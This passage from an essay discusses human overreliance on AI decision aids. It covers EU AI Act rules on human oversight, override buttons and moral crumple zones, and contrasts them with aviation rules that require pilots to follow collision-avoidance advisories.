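The European Union's AI Act does not draw the same line between supporting and directing. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 addresses overreliance on those that provide information as well as those that make recommendations. This makes sense, because the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues relied on false patient labels without receiving any recommendation.

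Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output too much.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports. Most hospital alerts the article covers would be in the second group. A simple rule that matches a drug with an allergy entry probably does not count as AI under the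 Act.

Article 14 encourages designers to provide an override button and to tell users about the system's weaknesses. A hard stop that nobody on the ward could release would be difficult to reconcile with the article, but the Saudi hospitals' version would be easier to defend because a second prescriber can release it.

The easiest way to address overreliance is to display a notice that the AI can make mistakes. This is unlikely to help much, since flawed recommendations misled even doctors in Pakistan who had trained in evaluating AI output. People would also soon stop reading a permanent notice.

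There is better evidence for asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer, and for showing them the system's confidence in each case. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a regulator could reasonably ask a maker what share of the system's wrong outputs users reject in testing. The maker would learn far more from measuring this than from counting how many users had read the notice.

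An override button can also create a moral crumple zone. If a hospital gives a doctor ten seconds to check each AI recommendation, the doctor can override it in principle but has no time to find out whether it is wrong. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If "support" includes enough time to check, it is likely to help the doctor more than the placement of the button.

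### Why pilots must follow the machine

Aviation rules establish in advance which instructions pilots must follow. Under International Civil Aviation Organization procedures, pilots must follow a resolution advisory from the collision avoidance system even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take priority over it.

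Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the rule also bars the controller from trying to alter the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. While the aircraft is off its assigned path because of the advisory, the controller is not responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. The controller therefore gives up authority and responsibility together, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone is blamed for something they had little control over. A pilot who follows the advisory has a clear defence, and the crew doesn't have to decide whether to follow the controller or the advisory with half a minute left, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen.

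The rule encourages designers to build systems that issue short commands without asking questions or giving reasons. This is consistent with the model, in which telling is better than asking, even at low precision, when missing an error would have extremely serious consequences.

However, the European radar data show that pilots do not always follow advisories they are legally required to obey. This duty may also give designers less reason to remove needless advisories, since the pilot is at fault for ignoring them.

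Giving the same authority to a less reliable system, or to one whose mistakes do more harm, would be dangerous. Requiring pilots to follow the icing aid, for example, would have made it harder for them to reject its advice when it was wrong. Requiring doctors to follow the penicillin alert would protect them from blame for cancelling an order, but most of the patients affected would lose the antibiotic that suited them best.
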